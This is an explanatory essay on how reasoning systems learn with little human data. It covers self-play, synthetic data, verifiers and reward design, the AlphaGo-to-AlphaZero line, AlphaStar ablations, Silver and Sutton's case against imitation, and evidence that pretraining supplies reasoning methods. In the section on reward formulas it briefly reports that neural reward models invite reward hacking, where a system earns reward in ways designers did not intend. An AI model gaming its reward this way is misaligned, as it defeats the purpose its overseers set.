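# Learning to reason without human demonstrations: self-play, synthetic data and what human data contributes

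## Where human input enters the training of a reasoning system

Most artificial intelligence systems that solve problems in mathematics, programming or science first learned from text that people wrote, and often from solutions that people worked out. A line of research that began with game-playing programs tries to do without some or all of that material. Its systems learn from games against themselves, formal proofs that a computer can check, programs that a computer can run, or data they generate themselves. This research is of practical interest because the supply of good human text is finite. It also addresses the older question of how much of reasoning a machine has to learn from people.

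Reasoning can be defined operationally, for comparing such systems, as reaching correct answers through intermediate steps on problems the system has not seen before. The steps may be lines of a proof, written working, or the moves that a chess program looks ahead. Anyone can apply the definition by setting fresh problems and marking the results, but they must check that the problems are new to the system. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind. They tested it on problems they had held back, which came from the even-numbered years of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, from 1990 onwards. It is harder to be sure that a problem is new to a model trained on much of the public web.

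This definition leaves open whether the steps a system writes are the ones that produced its answer, and whether anything in the system counts as understanding. It does not apply to questions without an agreed answer, which include most of ethics and politics. It also covers solving problems but not choosing them. Hubert and colleagues treat building new theory and judging which mathematics is interesting as work still to be done.

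### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Drawing tokens one after another from these probabilities produces text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers adjust the parameters until the model predicts a vast body of existing text as well as it can. The result is called a base model. People wrote most of that text, which includes textbooks, exam solutions and commented code, although nobody marks anything right or wrong at this stage.

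Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, this material is demonstrations from human experts or a stronger model. In a human demonstration, a person shows how to do a task. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats a demonstration as a triple (x, c, y) of question, working and answer. The working is a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Training minimises the average of −log π(c, y | x), where π(c, y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that working and answer given the question. The lower this average, the more closely the model imitates the demonstrations.

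Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with trial and error. The model produces an output, a rule gives that output a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In the form now common for reasoning, developers supply only pairs (x, y) of a question and its correct answer. The model writes its own working and answer y′, and training maximises the average of a reward r(y′, y) that depends on whether the answer is right. The procedure that checks the answer, called a verifier, may compare it with a known result, run a program, or check a proof line by line.

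*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model by having it write 16 outputs for each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the spread of the rewards, then makes outputs that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A person or an automated process therefore has to find problems that the model solves only some of the time.

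Synthetic data is training data that a program or model produces, rather than data recorded from people or the world. The term describes only the last step in producing the data, so synthetic data can still derive from human work. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems written by a language model. The model produced them by translating about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical language, and people had originally posed problems of that kind.

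Self-play generates training data without a stock of existing examples. In symmetric self-play, two copies of a system compete, so the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, and the result of the game provides the reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) this way (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). In asymmetric self-play, a proposer sets tasks and a solver attempts them. One language model can play both roles under different instructions. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces self-play back to the backgammon program TD-Gammon in 1995, and the formal proposer-solver version to a 2017 paper.

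In asymmetric self-play, a proposer writes problems for a solver. Unlike a chess player, a proposer rewarded for defeating its opponent could write impossible problems, so designers have to give it a different goal. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer's reward is zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise one minus the solver's success rate.

### Eight points of entry

Human input can enter the training of a reasoning system at eight points: the pretraining text, the worked solutions, the problems, the answers, the verifier, the rules of the environment, the reward formula, and the choice of settings and tests.

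Most people use "human data" to mean pretraining text and worked solutions, which overlap. Skipping supervised fine-tuning withholds only the solutions collected for that stage. The base model was already trained on any worked examples in the pretraining text.

Training a reasoning system can require a supply of problems without requiring their answers. In a board game a single starting position is enough, because play leads from it to every other position. Mathematics has no such position, as Hubert and colleagues point out, so a prover needs a large and varied stock of statements to attempt, but it does not need an answer key. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks each proof directly. Guo and colleagues did need a key for their mathematics questions, because their verifier compares final answers with it. Answers need not be supplied where a machine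 can compute or check the result by itself, which is a large part of why games, proofs and code recur in this literature.

People also build the verifier and the environment. The environment determines what the system observes, which actions it can take, what each action does and when an attempt ends. The rules of Go fit on a page, but AlphaProof's environment includes Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that people have written in Lean. AlphaProof's designers also added about 100 elementary theorems of their own. Liu and colleagues report that major AI companies are considering spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments.

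The reward formula converts a verdict into a number, and its details affect what a system learns. AlphaProof loses a point for every proof step, which favours short proofs. When a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts. Hubert and colleagues chose this over the more natural option of adding the parts together because it encourages the system to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. Guo and colleagues did not use neural networks to assign rewards for reasoning tasks because they found that, in long training runs, such networks are prone to reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way that the designers did not intend. They went back to human annotation for tasks such as writing, where they had no reliable rule for assigning rewards.

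Finally, human input enters through the choice of settings and the tests used to compare them. People choose the network size, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, often by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best. If the test uses human data, this choice passes a little information about that data into the system, even if the system never trains on it.

### What "no human data" removes

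Claims to have trained a system without human data rarely cover all eight points. DeepMind removed human input from its Go programs in stages. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which first learned to imitate expert moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero started from random play. According to *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), its only input was the stones on the board, whereas earlier versions also received some hand-engineered features. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the same change as a shift from game databases to self-play, in a game for which no scientist had found successful rules of thumb.

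AlphaZero learned without human demonstrations, but it still relied on human input. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not exploit the fact that the rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. Its designers list the domain knowledge they kept: the complete rules, a network whose layout matches the grid of the board, exploration noise scaled to the typical number of legal moves, and a cap on the length of games. The rules define winning, but nothing on the list explains how to play well. Millions of expert positions, by contrast, show how people try to win.

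The label "zero" is used more loosely for language models. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it means that Guo and colleagues skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions. They kept the pretrained base model, the questions and the answers. The Absolute Zero Reasoner goes further, since the model writes its own problems and Python computes the answers. This is why the subtitle of *Absolute Zero* is "Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data".

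Yet this system, too, starts from a pretrained model. Zhao and colleagues gave it one trivial program as a seed and remark that the base model could have started without it, which implies that pretraining had already taught the model to write working Python. The choice of base model also mattered, since average mathematics scores rose by 15.2 points with a base specialised in code and by 10.9 with a general one.

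Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, also remove the pretraining text. Two networks start from random parameters. One writes programs for a minimal computer that can in principle run any computation, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. Neither network trains on natural data, but the researchers chose settings by how well the second network predicted web text and DNA, which they acknowledge as limited leakage. The networks have fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers tested them on prediction and a few small tasks such as reversing a string, so the result counts as reasoning only on a generous reading of the definition.

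The table sets the six systems against the eight points. "None" means that people supplied nothing there directly.

| Point of entry | AlphaGo | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero Reasoner | Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | None | None | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | Yes, through DeepSeek-V3 Base | Yes, through Qwen or Llama base models | None |
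| Worked solutions | 30 million positions with expert moves | None | About 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib | None after pretraining | None after pretraining | None |
| Problems | The starting position | The starting position | About 1 million, which a model turned into 80 million | Curated questions | One seed program; the model writes the rest | None; a network writes programs |
| Answers | None; the game has a result | None; the game has a result | None; a proof or disproof settles each statement | Known answers and test cases | None; Python computes them | None; the program's output is the target |
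| Verifier | Scoring rules of Go | Scoring rules of each game | Lean | Answer matching; a compiler with tests | Python | None; prediction error takes its place |
| Rules of the environment | Rules of Go, plus hand-made input features | Rules of each game | Lean, Mathlib and some additions | A template: reasoning first, then the answer | Python without risky packages or random outputs; three task types | A language of eight instructions and ten shortcuts |
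| Reward formula | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | +1, 0 or −1 | −1 per proof step | Correctness plus format, equally weighted | Correctness for the solver; difficulty short of impossibility for the proposer | Learning progress, in a form chosen after a search |
| Settings and tests | Matches against programs and a European champion | Noise scaling and length cap; matches against champion programs | Competition problems that experts formalised | Human examinations and coding contests | Human benchmarks in code and mathematics | Settings tuned on web text and DNA; tests on natural data |

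Every column of the table contains some human input. The entries in the upper rows disappear first, and outside board games the design work in the lower rows seems to grow as they do. AlphaZero could take its reward directly from the rules of chess, but Cowsik and colleagues had to invent one. They first considered rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict, saw that random bytes would satisfy this rule, and tried several alternatives at small scale.

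Researchers disagree about the value of the human input marked in the upper rows of the table. Some think human data limits a system, because a system that learns by copying people takes on their limits along with their skill. Others think human data is essential, because trial and error succeeds only when pretraining on human text has already put most of the reasoning in place. A third view is that computation alone can supply universal structure, meaning patterns such as copying, recursion and hierarchy that recur across many sources of data. On this view, human data supplies contingent information, meaning facts about our particular world that no amount of reasoning could derive.

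## The case that human data holds machines back

David Silver and Richard Sutton have made the best-known case that human data limits what a machine can learn. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and its successors, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. They argue from the history of AI and from the nature of imitation, and their main evidence comes from board games.

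### The arguments against imitation

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation have done far better than methods built on human knowledge. Sutton argues that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan each project as if the amount available were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. The added knowledge helps for a while, but then progress stalls, and systems with less built-in knowledge and more computation do better. In chess, deep search beat programs designed around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced rules about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton recommends search and learning because both keep improving as computation grows.

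The essay is about knowledge that researchers build in by hand. Language models are a harder case, because they absorb human knowledge through a general learning method that uses enormous amounts of computation. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, positive because they improved with computation as long as there was more internet text to take in, and negative because the finite supply of text eventually holds them back. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, sums up the position differently, as the view that language models cannot learn on the job, so a system that can will make them obsolete however large they become.

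Silver and Sutton argue against imitation itself in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). A model trained to imitate people reaches its lowest possible loss when it gives each output the same probability that people do. This objective favours common outputs over rare ones regardless of quality, and it does not reward an output better than any a person would produce.

A model that imitates people can still outperform them when their mistakes differ. Suppose many club players find the best move in a position 60% of the time, and their mistakes are scattered over several other moves. A network trained on their games gives the best move a probability of 0.6, so a program that always plays the move the network rates most probable will find the best move every time. But imitation preserves the errors that most people share.

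Silver and Sutton are concerned with errors that people share. A machine trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, they write, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such testing, a machine would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They claim only that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman ability across many important topics.

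Silver and Sutton also argue that the supply of useful human data is limited. The research group Epoch AI projects that developers will have used all public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, sometime between 2026 and 2032, according to The Next Web's *the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'*. Silver and Sutton count only the data that can still improve a strong system. That amount is smaller, and it shrinks as the system improves. A grandmaster, for example, learns nothing from a beginner's chess manual. Any fixed procedure for generating data has the same defect, since a good enough learner will outgrow it. Data from the learner's own actions does not run out in this way, because a player reaches new positions as it improves.

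Human judgement can limit a system even after it stops imitating people. If an expert scores proposed experiments before anyone runs them, the system cannot discover one that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after an action. A health assistant's reward, for example, could depend on changes in a user's resting heart rate and sleep rather than on a doctor's opinion of its advice.

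### From backgammon to Go

An early success of self-play was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote in the early 1990s. Its neural network started with random parameters and learned to estimate each player's chance of winning from a given position. As the program played against itself, the training algorithm moved the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one. Sutton had published this method, temporal difference learning, in 1988. With only the raw board as input, TD-Gammon roughly matched Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from expert moves. It approached the best human players only after Tesauro added features that backgammon experts consider important, so both sides of the debate over human data can cite it.

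AlphaGo also mixed human knowledge with self-play. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016, as Maclean's reported in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*. Starting from imitation had not confined it to human moves. In the second game, it played a move that DeepMind estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times.

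Human data was still useful to AlphaGo. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained two versions of the network that supplied candidate moves to its search. One learned only by imitating experts, and the other was trained further through self-play. The self-play version was the stronger player by itself, but the imitative version worked better inside the search. The researchers suggested that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best one.

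### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without the expert games. Its network takes in a position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player about to move. Both outputs are useless at first because the network's parameters start at random.

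The program does not play directly from p. Before each move it runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that new position once, and the search uses the result to update a running average for every move on the line. At each step along the way, the search follows the move with the highest score:

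score = Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far after the move, p is the probability the network gives the move, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high probability from the network but few visits, and it shrinks as n grows.

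In an invented position with three legal moves, and with c set to 1, the network rates move A highest, but after 25 visits the search has found that B leads to better positions.

| Move | Network's p | Average value Q after 25 visits | Visits so far | Score | Visits after 100 | Search's π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 15 | 0.24 | 20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.49 | 75 | 0.75 |
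| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.28 | 5 | 0.05 |

B has the highest score, so it gets the next visit. If the averages stay the same, B also gets most of the remaining visits. When the search stops, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a second list, π. The network gave B a probability of 0.30, and the search has raised it to 0.75.

Early in a game, the program chooses its move at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. Later it plays the most visited move. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a position if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Every position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets, π and z. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

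(z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves. The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to suggest at once what the search found only after many simulations. The last term, called regularization, discourages large parameters, and the constant λ sets its strength.

If the network's v for the example position was 0.10 and the player to move went on to win, the value term is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. With natural logarithms, the policy term is −(0.20 log 0.60 + 0.75 log 0.30 + 0.05 log 0.10), or about 1.12. If p matched π, this term would fall to about 0.69, its minimum for this target. Training therefore raises the network's probability for B and lowers it for A and C. It also raises v, but one win is weak evidence that a position is good, so v becomes accurate only over many games.

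The next games use the improved network. Its suggestions direct the search towards better moves, so the search finds still better ones, and these become the new targets. This loop is the clearest example of data that improves along with the learner. Search still helped a lot at the end of training. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the largest AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055 when it played directly from p and 5,185 with search.

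AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi as well as Go, with 800 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it won at least 55% of its games against the current best one. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continuously. It also allowed for draws, which are common in chess.

### What the matches showed

The programs trained without human games beat their predecessors and the strongest conventional programs of the time.

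| Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training | AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, with a larger network | AlphaGo Master, a later version that began with human games | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero at chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| AlphaZero at shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
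| AlphaZero at Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Some chess players objected that the time limit and memory settings had handicapped Stockfish. Silver and colleagues ran a longer match under tournament time limits for the version of the paper published in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It had won the original match while searching about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. But its training used a lot of computation, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

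Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also compared self-play directly with imitation by training a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict expert moves from an online Go server. The imitation network played better at first and remained better at predicting the moves of human professionals, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Playing well was therefore a different skill from predicting expert moves. AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders, a capturing sequence that people learn as beginners, only late in its training.

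This comparison shows that imitation alone is a poor way to reach the highest level in Go, and that human games are unnecessary there. It does not show that human games do lasting harm to a program that later learns from self-play. The match against AlphaGo Master is more direct evidence on that question, because Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network but started from human games. However, Master also used hand-made input features and an older way of evaluating positions, so the human games alone cannot explain its defeat. Master had also beaten top professionals in 60 online games without a loss, so starting from human data did not limit a Go program to human level if it went on to learn from self-play.

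Sutton told the Sequoia podcast that AlphaZero felt like a vindication, but that the result "could have gone either way" because prior knowledge can help. He thinks prior knowledge and learning need not conflict, but that they have in practice because researchers attached to existing knowledge tended to play down learning.

### What a board game provides

AlphaZero's method relies on features of board games that most real-world problems lack. Exact rules determine who wins and let the search compute the consequences of any move. A computer can also simulate the game perfectly and quickly, which let AlphaGo Zero play 4.9 million games in three days.

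The exact simulator also supplies most of the detail in the training targets. The result of a game is one number shared by all its positions, but the search produces a separate π for each position. A system that cannot search ahead has much less to learn from. Dwarkesh Patel points out that a language model rewarded only for its final result gains a small, fixed amount of information from each attempt, even when the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens. He argues that animals learn far more from the same stretch of experience by observing how the world responds.

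Silver and Sutton accept that reinforcement learning never moved successfully from simulation to reality. It mastered closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, but real problems are open-ended and have many rewards that are hard to define. They say language models took over because human text covers an enormous range of tasks. In their view, the field lost a machine's ability to discover knowledge for itself in the change.

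They propose replacing a game's clear winner with measurements people already take, such as costs, error rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked for help with fitness, a learned reward function would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts, and the user's later feedback would correct the combination. They propose replacing a game's exact rules with a world model, which learns to predict the results of the system's actions and which the system could use to plan.

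Some evidence supports the second proposal. Silver's group at DeepMind built MuZero, which searches ahead as AlphaZero does but uses a learned model in place of the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also played Atari video games well. But it learned that model from millions of games run on a computer programmed with the exact rules.

Silver and Sutton's answer on rewards has less support. Many of the proposed signals are imperfect measures of what people want, and some, such as exam results, depend on tests that people wrote. Real experience is also slow to gather. They note that trials of a new drug cannot be completed overnight, although they mention this as a possible brake on AI's self-improvement. A method that needs millions of attempts cannot get them from clinical trials. Their early signs of the new era, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reasoning model, both learned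 in domains where a machine can check the answer, which are closer to board games than to medicine.

Their idea of experience includes people. They remark that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. A user who reports whether a cake tasted good provides a grounded reward, but an expert who judges the recipe in advance does not.

In the podcast, Sutton argued that animals never learn from examples of correct outputs, because nobody can show them how to move their own muscles, and that even a child told that the capital of France is Paris has to work out how to pronounce the name. He called school a recent human invention and a distraction from the essence of intelligence. One of the hosts, Sonya Huang, replied that squirrels cannot prove theorems and that people go to school to learn how. Sutton answered that the abilities people regard as most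 intelligent are fairly easy for computers, while ordinary ones such as moving and seeing are hard. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, conceded more, agreeing that machines should learn from human culture as part of their experience. That would leave a large role for human knowledge in mathematics, which people have developed over many generations.

### Sutton's objection to synthetic data

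In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start a new laboratory, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He founded the new company, Oak Lab, with Javed. Many AI companies hope that synthetic data will make up for the shortage of human text. Sutton called this "a big mistake" on the Sequoia podcast.

The reason is that the world is vastly more complex than any system that has to act in it, which Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. It must be, since it contains many other such systems, and two equally complex minds cannot hold complete models of each other. A program that generates training data describes a much smaller world. It leaves out, for instance, how a particular robot's motors will wear or what an investor across the table is thinking. A system can therefore only approximate the world, and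 it has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in.

Javed added that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is worth generating. To use synthetic data to train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first need experts who know what the right data looks like. The drone could instead learn from its own flights. On this argument, synthetic data brings back the dependence on human knowledge that *The Bitter Lesson* warned against.

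Huang objected that newer self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers had built the simulators, and how often they had fixed them after the cars met something unexpected on the road. Javed thought a system should learn from simulators it makes itself, because it can correct them whenever they don't match its experience.

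That reply narrows the objection. Under the big world hypothesis, a simulator that a machine builds for itself must also be far smaller than the world. Its advantage is that experience keeps correcting it, whereas a human-made simulator improves only when an engineer notices a fault. The argument is therefore a strong reason to keep learning from the world after training, but a weaker reason to avoid synthetic data altogether, particularly for a system that will later encounter the real world.

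Sutton's objection also does not apply to AlphaZero. Self-play games are synthetic data in the broad sense that a program produces them, but a Go simulator is complete because the rules fully define the game. The Next Web makes a similar point about mathematics and code, where the objection is weakest because a machine can check the answers. The objection is strongest for tasks that involve other people or physical machines, which the successes in games did not reach.

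People who want machines to learn from experience disagree about simulation. In 2025 Silver and Sutton gave readings from a materials simulator as an example of grounded reward. By 2026 Sutton was arguing that any simulation of the world is "microscopic", while Silver had started a company whose investors say it plans to train a machine in a purpose-built world.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run this London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence. It aims to build "superlearners", systems that use reinforcement learning to surpass human intelligence in many domains. In the April 2026 WIRED interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver likened human data to a fossil fuel.

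Huang and Lin give a more detailed description in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, but they are interested parties, as the piece announces an investment by Sequoia Capital, the venture capital firm that also produces the podcast on which Sutton spoke. They write that the system will have "No pre-training. No imitation" and will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They suggest that it could rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them.

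If the company keeps to this plan, it will remove the pretraining text and the worked solutions, but someone will still have to design the world and decide what earns reward. Those choices would matter far more than they did in Go, where the rules already existed. The plan also includes rediscovering language. Machines that have to cooperate might well invent one, but they could not arrive at English unless their world contained it.

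Investors backed the idea in April 2026, when Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. It was the largest seed round (first major round of funding) that any European company had raised. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

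The six "cofounders" had joined by September, and four of them had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Three of those four had helped build AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II that began by imitating human players. The company confirmed to Kahn that the six had joined but declined to comment further. It does not appear to have published experimental results, so the public evidence for its approach is still the work Silver and others did at DeepMind.

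## The case that machine reasoning rests on human data

Outside board games, most systems that reason well have started from human data. Some researchers think this was necessary, because a model with random parameters will almost never produce a correct solution that training can reward. Others point out that models learn methods as well as facts from human text, or that a system that learns only from itself may settle on ways of acting that people do not share.

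### The odds of a first success

A model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so learning by trial and error depends on the chance of a first success. Suppose only one sequence of tokens solves a problem, and it is 200 tokens long. If a model gives each correct token a probability of p, it writes the whole solution with probability p^200. The last column of the table below assumes 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for each question.

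| Probability of each needed token | Chance of writing the whole solution | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (uniform choice from the vocabulary) | About 1 in 10^940 | Effectively zero |
| 90% | About 7 in 10 billion | About 1 in 90 million |
| 99% | About 13% | About 90% |

Pretraining on human text moves a model from the top row of the table towards the bottom row. A model that predicts text well puts most of its probability on grammatical sentences, legal algebra and plausible next steps. Raising the per-token probability from 90% to 99% makes success about 190 million times more likely.

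Although real problems have many acceptable solutions, a learner that chooses tokens uniformly at random would almost never find one. If 10^100 different texts of 200 tokens all solved the problem, it would still find one only once in about 10^840 tries. If the learner skips the working and guesses a single-token final answer, it will be right once in 50,000 tries, but rewarding that guess doesn't teach it any reasoning steps.

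Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, argues in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek needed a base model that already guessed well to create R1-Zero.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a general version for a simplified class of language models. They define a coverage coefficient

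C = max π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the base model, π\* is the best model that training could reach, and the maximum runs over all questions x and responses y. If π\* almost always writes the one correct solution, C is about 1 divided by the base model's chance of writing it. In the example above, C is about 7 at 99% per token and 1.4 billion at 90%. Any algorithm that learns by sampling from these models needs at least about C samples, up to a cap that depends on how strongly training penalises departures from the base model. Cleverer exploration can reduce the number of answers that need checking, but it cannot avoid this cost in computation.

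The bound applies to whole solutions. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores step by step needs good coverage only of each next token. A model that gives each correct token a 90% probability would have little trouble meeting that requirement.

### StarCraft without human replays

DeepMind tested how much its 2019 StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, depended on human data by training versions with different amounts of it. Self-play normally produces a winner, so the program still gets rewards, unlike a model facing a mathematics problem it cannot solve. The difficulty is finding new strategies, because a player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and a game lasts thousands of steps. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of a program that has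 learned to fight with ground units. Its first clumsy attempts to use aircraft make it lose more often, so training discourages them long before the program could learn to use aircraft well.

AlphaStar used recordings of human games at several stages of training. It first learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then penalized it whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the network trained to imitate humans. In some games, it also received a reward for following a strategy from a recording, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. The researchers added these uses one at a time in a smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races.

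| Use of human replays | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus strategies from human replays | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent, "Very Easy", scores 418. Without human data, AlphaStar scored below that opponent. When human play served only as a starting point, reinforcement learning added just 84 points to imitation. The penalty added another 380, so the human games also helped guide exploration throughout training.

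The experiment stopped after 10 billion steps. It shows that human replays greatly reduced the exploration AlphaStar needed, but a better exploration method might have replaced them.

### A ladder of easier problems

A learner can find a long solution in small steps. Suppose someone supplies 200 problems, each needing one more token than the last, and the model keeps what it has learned. The model then has to find only one new token per problem, which takes about 50,000 random tries. The whole series takes about 10 million tries, compared with about 10^940 to guess all 200 tokens at once.

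Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that such a curriculum can work even if training rewards only final answers. Their puzzle lists the links of two separate chains and asks for the last point of the chain that contains a given starting point. The closer the starting point is to the end of its chain, the fewer steps the puzzle takes. With enough of these easy examples, a one-layer transformer (a small version of the network behind most language models) learns to follow the chain link by link and can then solve harder cases than it trained on. Without enough of them, its behaviour barely changes, even if training time grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

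A curriculum can therefore replace much of what human text provides, but only if the easy problems use the same method as the hard ones and lead up to them without large gaps. The proof also assumes a network that can output only points on the chains, which removes most of the search that a 50,000-token vocabulary would require. The right order of problems is obvious for this puzzle, but in mathematics the nearest equivalent is the sequence of exercises in textbooks, which people have refined over generations. A proposer that writes its own exercises has to find a comparable order.

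A model may also need little pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning extended a model's reasoning to rare contexts only if pretraining had included examples of them, but a minimal number was enough.

### Methods learned from text

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested what pretraining text contributes to a model's factual answers and to its reasoning. They gave 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple linear equations. They then ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by their influence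 on each answer.

Influence here means the estimated change in the log-probability of an answer if a document had more weight in training. Retraining the model for every document would be far too expensive, so the researchers approximated it as

influence ≈ gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here gₐ and g_d are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the document. Each gradient points in the direction in parameter space in which its loss rises fastest. If the gradients point the same way, learning from the document also makes the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse corrects for the curvature.

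Documents that influenced a model's answer to one reasoning question tended to influence its answers to others of the same type, even though the numbers in the questions differed. This suggests that the model wasn't simply looking up the answers, because different questions should then depend on different documents, as they mostly did for factual questions. The pattern was also mostly absent for control questions that looked similar to the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

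The top-ranked documents also contained answers to factual questions more often than answers to reasoning questions. The researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Yet other documents in the sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

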